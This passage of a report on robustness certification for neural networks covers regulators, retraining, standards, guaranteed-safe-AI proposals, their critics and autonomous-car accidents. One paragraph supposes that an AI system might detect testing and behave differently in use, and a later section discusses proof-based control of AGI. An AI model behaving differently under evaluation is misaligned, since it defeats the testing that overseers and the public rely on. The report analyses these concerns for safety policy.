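Medical authorities look mainly at what the maker intends the software to do. In the United States, software that gives patients a diagnosis or treatment advice is generally a medical device. Some software for clinicians is exempt if the clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations. The FDA's digital health advisers discussed generative AI at their first meeting in November 2024. Under current EU rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent assessment before sale. Neither the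 US nor the EU rules limit how often the software's decisions may change when the input is reworded.

A company would therefore probably need approval to sell the message-sorting tool. A general chatbot usually does not need approval, even if a patient pastes the same message into it, because its maker does not market it for medical use.

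## Why has adoption been slow, and is the demand disputed?

Few products come with a robustness certificate, partly because verifiers are limited. A company also can't be sure that an authority will accept a certificate, and it may have to repeat the work when it retrains the network. Some researchers doubt that certificates address the failures that hurt people.

### No agreed target

A company can't plan its evidence without knowing how much the authority will require. For the landing camera, 299 test images without a failure support a claim about 99% of covered inputs. If the authority later asks for 99.9%, the company needs 2,995 images, each from a different landing.

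Levy and Perl see the missing number as the central gap in AI regulation. Levy has a stake in the argument because he helped develop RoMA, one of the tools they recommend for testing against such a number. But Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, reach a similar conclusion about the robustness requirement in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by then was a general overview of test methods for neural networks.

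Tamponi and colleagues don't think a single tolerance for every product would help, because the right one depends on which errors matter. A video filter for children should block some harmless videos if that keeps harmful ones out. A shop may accept false alarms from its theft detector if the detector catches most thieves. The relevant disturbances also differ between products. Software that reads CT scans, for example, has to handle different scanner models, patient sizes and radiation doses.

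They propose general standards for principles and terms, and separate standards that identify each field's risks and suitable tests. Metrology already works this way. For example, OIML sets its limits for scales in a document specific to scales. On this view, the AI Act's vague wording matters less than the lack of an equivalent document for landing cameras or pedestrian detectors.

### Retraining

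Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that retraining creates new certification questions, but it cites no regulator or project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's position is that a company that changes the development environment or the computer that runs an approved network must analyse which objectives it has to meet again, and the earlier approval does not automatically carry over. EASA told Halldale that companies will have to introduce new versions of a network through a controlled and documented process.

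Retraining a network invalidates the proofs about its old weights, but the requirement, the disturbance formulas and the qualified tools remain usable. Repeating the 299 proofs would take only about eight hours. New test images are probably the greater expense, because a company that retrains its network on the images that failed can't use them again as independent evidence. A company that retrains three times would need four sets of 299 images.

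The Lipschitz limit of a network with orthogonal layers holds for any weights that training produces, so only the margins and safe radii have to be recalculated when the weights change. Accuracy comparisons leave out this advantage.

Most research does not account for retraining. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies and found that nearly all apply formal methods only after training. One exception runs several retrained networks in a car alongside the active network, which alone controls the car. Monitors check every version against safety rules, and a new version takes over if it does better. This tests the networks in real driving but proves nothing about situations the car has not encountered.

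### Skills and incentives

The claim that few people understand both network verification and safety assessment is plausible but mostly asserted. EASA told Halldale that its framework addresses developing expertise in both companies and authorities, which suggests that EASA considers current expertise insufficient but doesn't show how large the shortage is. The misunderstandings between specialists at CERN are the experience of one organisation. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) draws on 30 interviews, but they concern verifying conventional software.

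Companies also risk building their evidence around drafts that later change. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* notes that several areas need more research to find practicable ways to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the FAA and EASA don't agree on a common process, duplicate approvals could make machine learning too expensive for aircraft. They give no cost figures, and all three work for companies that would have to pay for those approvals.

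The best direct evidence on the effort that proofs require comes from *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a network for dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high. The researchers report that training the network, deciding what to prove and proving it took a lot of time. They expect this to limit industry's interest where no safety-critical property needs verification. Their aim was to show that the method works, so they did not evaluate how well the network doses patients, which a company would also have to do.

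The maker of a certified network may not recover this cost, because customers notice the loss of accuracy but can't easily compare certificates that use different perturbation sets. This explanation is inferred from the incentives, not from sales data. Approval may also take a long time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that work with a person as a team.

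Some customers want a different kind of assurance. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that a system is unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track how it reaches decisions. A proven bound on sensitivity would not satisfy this demand, because a network with such a bound can still be impossible to understand.

### How electromagnetic limits became binding

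Aviation authorities once faced a similar problem with radio interference. In the 1980s, aircraft makers were replacing mechanical controls with electronic ones, which strong radio and radar transmitters could disturb. The FAA at first wrote special conditions for individual aircraft, as EASA now does for neural networks. In 1987, the FAA commissioned a survey of the radio fields that aircraft could encounter in the United States. American and European experts later agreed on common field strengths, and the FAA made them binding in 2007. Systems whose failure would be catastrophic must now keep working in pulses of up to 3,000 volts per metre, compared with a nominal 10 volts per metre in OIML's test for scales.

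Reported incidents can speed up this process. In 1994, after reports that radio signals had made powered wheelchairs move by themselves, the US Food and Drug Administration told manufacturers to make the wheelchairs withstand radio fields of 20 volts per metre.

The EU's first immunity law for ordinary products, a 1989 directive, was as vague as Article 15. It required electrical equipment to have adequate immunity to interference but gave no figure. Standards supplied the figures, and compliance became mandatory in 1996. The general standards now call for 3 volts per metre in homes and offices and 10 in industry. A vague law can therefore lead to binding limits if someone writes the standards. In the United States, Congress gave the communications regulator the power to set immunity limits for home electronics in 1982, but the regulator has mostly left that power unused and relied on voluntary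 standards.

These limits were possible because radio fields don't depend on the product. Engineers could also measure some of a network's disturbances in advance, for instance by recording how bright the glare gets on thousands of landing approaches. They can't survey adversarial examples this way, because those depend on the network. Numerical limits therefore seem much more achievable for glare, blur and vibration than for arbitrary changes to pixels.

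### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want far stronger guarantees than a limit on sensitivity. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. For the landing camera, the world model would cover the aircraft, the wind and the images, and the specification could limit the probability of leaving the runway.

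Proponents of certification mainly argue that people or other AI systems will try to defeat safety measures. Testing can't rule out that an attacker is better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently in use. Statistical tests like Levy and Perl's RoMA would not answer these concerns, since RoMA measures only accidental failures.

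Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make a more ambitious case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They argue that mathematical proof is the most powerful way to control AGI, because even a system far more intelligent than its makers cannot do something that is provably impossible. They propose computer hardware that runs only programs with the required proofs.

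In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling a drug without them already is. To show that proofs about learned behaviour are possible, he describes a network that learned to add numbers. A program extracted the network's method as ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. Addition also has an exact definition, which pedestrian detection lacks.

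The comparison with drugs supports requiring something weaker than proof. A trial can show that a side effect is rare, but it can't guarantee that the next patient will be safe. A regulator that treated AI like drugs would therefore set limits on failure rates and accept statistical evidence that systems meet them.

### The critics' case

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues questioned the focus on tiny perturbations. They found no convincing real case in which an attacker has to make changes too small to notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. An attacker can also look for an unaltered image that the network already gets wrong. AD-CERT's student network from the section on bounded networks misclassifies about 21% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker who tries such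 images at random needs about five attempts on average. Gilmer and colleagues consider small perturbations a reasonable subject for basic research but object to presenting the results as security.

The guaranteed-safety proposals avoid this objection by covering harm in the real world, but they need a model of that world. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend their time on threat modelling, working out directly what could cause harm and whether the defences would stop it. He was speaking for himself and supports formal verification as one method among several.

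Hatfield-Dodds's main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that machines for making DNA should first prove that each sequence is safe for people. He says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They suggest inferring these facts from data and making cautious allowances for uncertainty, which would make the guarantee only as good as those allowances.

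Hatfield-Dodds also says that proofs are irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. That claim is too strong for small networks, because Murray found false certificates at the usual radii only after deliberately altering the weights.

Advocates reply that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This is convincing for a simple backup controller, where movements follow known physics, but less so for pedestrian detection, where the right answer is hard to define. Advocates also expect AI to write many of the proofs, though engineers would still have to decide what to prove. AI has already helped build one leading verifier, vibecheck.

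Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits, not just practical ones. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone doesn't make the approach hopeless, since exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete and tools still settle many cases.

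A correct proof can also show that software meets a bad requirement. Levy and Perl cite a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software largely did what its requirements specified. It pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A proof that the software met its requirements would not have helped. A requirement that limited the effect of one faulty sensor could have exposed the danger. However, the software was not a neural network, and the sensor error was large.

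### Would a bound have prevented known accidents?

The critics' claim can be checked against accidents involving automated cars, whose perception probably relied at least partly on trained networks. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the first four cases below. The engineering firm Exponent examined the Cruise accident for Cruise's lawyers, and the Waymo findings come from Waymo itself.

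| Accident | Finding | Would a proven limit on the effect of small input changes have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016: Tesla hits a crossing truck | The system was not designed to detect crossing traffic | No |
| Tempe, Arizona, 2018: Uber test car hits a woman pushing a bicycle | The software kept changing her label and discarding her earlier positions | Probably not |
| Mountain View, California, 2018: Tesla hits a motorway barrier | The camera software failed to keep the car in its lane | Possibly, if the limit covered worn lane markings |
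| Delray Beach, Florida, 2019: Tesla hits a crossing truck | The system did not consistently detect and track the truck | Unclear |
| San Francisco, 2023: Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian | The software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over | No |
| Phoenix, Arizona, 2023: two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup | The software mispredicted the path of a vehicle towed at an angle | No |

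The Tempe accident can be read as a case of excessive sensitivity. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, when it was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 28 metres. But the software switched its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each new label erased the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

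A robustness certificate would have covered altered versions of one sensor reading, but these readings differed because both the woman and the car were moving. The label could also have been consistently wrong. If the software had kept classifying her as "other", it might have continued to treat her as stationary. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. This made the system less dependent on the label but did not make the classifier more robust.

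The Mountain View crash is the best candidate for one that certification could have prevented. The NTSB attributed the steering error to limitations of the camera software, which may have followed a more visible line on the wrong side of the lane. A requirement that the lane estimate stay steady as paint fades would have addressed this kind of failure directly. To prove that the system met this requirement, engineers would have needed a realistic mathematical model of worn paint. Proving robustness only to tiny, independent pixel changes would probably not have been enough.

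These six cases support the critics' view of small perturbations, but they can't settle the wider dispute. The published findings don't show whether investigators tested how slight changes to the recorded images would have affected the software, so the investigators may have missed some excessive sensitivity. None of the accidents involved an attacker, the main concern of Dalrymple and colleagues. NHTSA's inquiry into glare and dust could strengthen the case for limits on sensitivity to natural disturbances if it confirms the alleged failures.

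A sensitivity requirement also specifies which changes a network must respond to, and this half might have been more useful in several of these accidents. At Williston, for example, if the system had been required to respond whenever a truck crossed the road ahead, it would have been clear before any test that the design could not meet that requirement.
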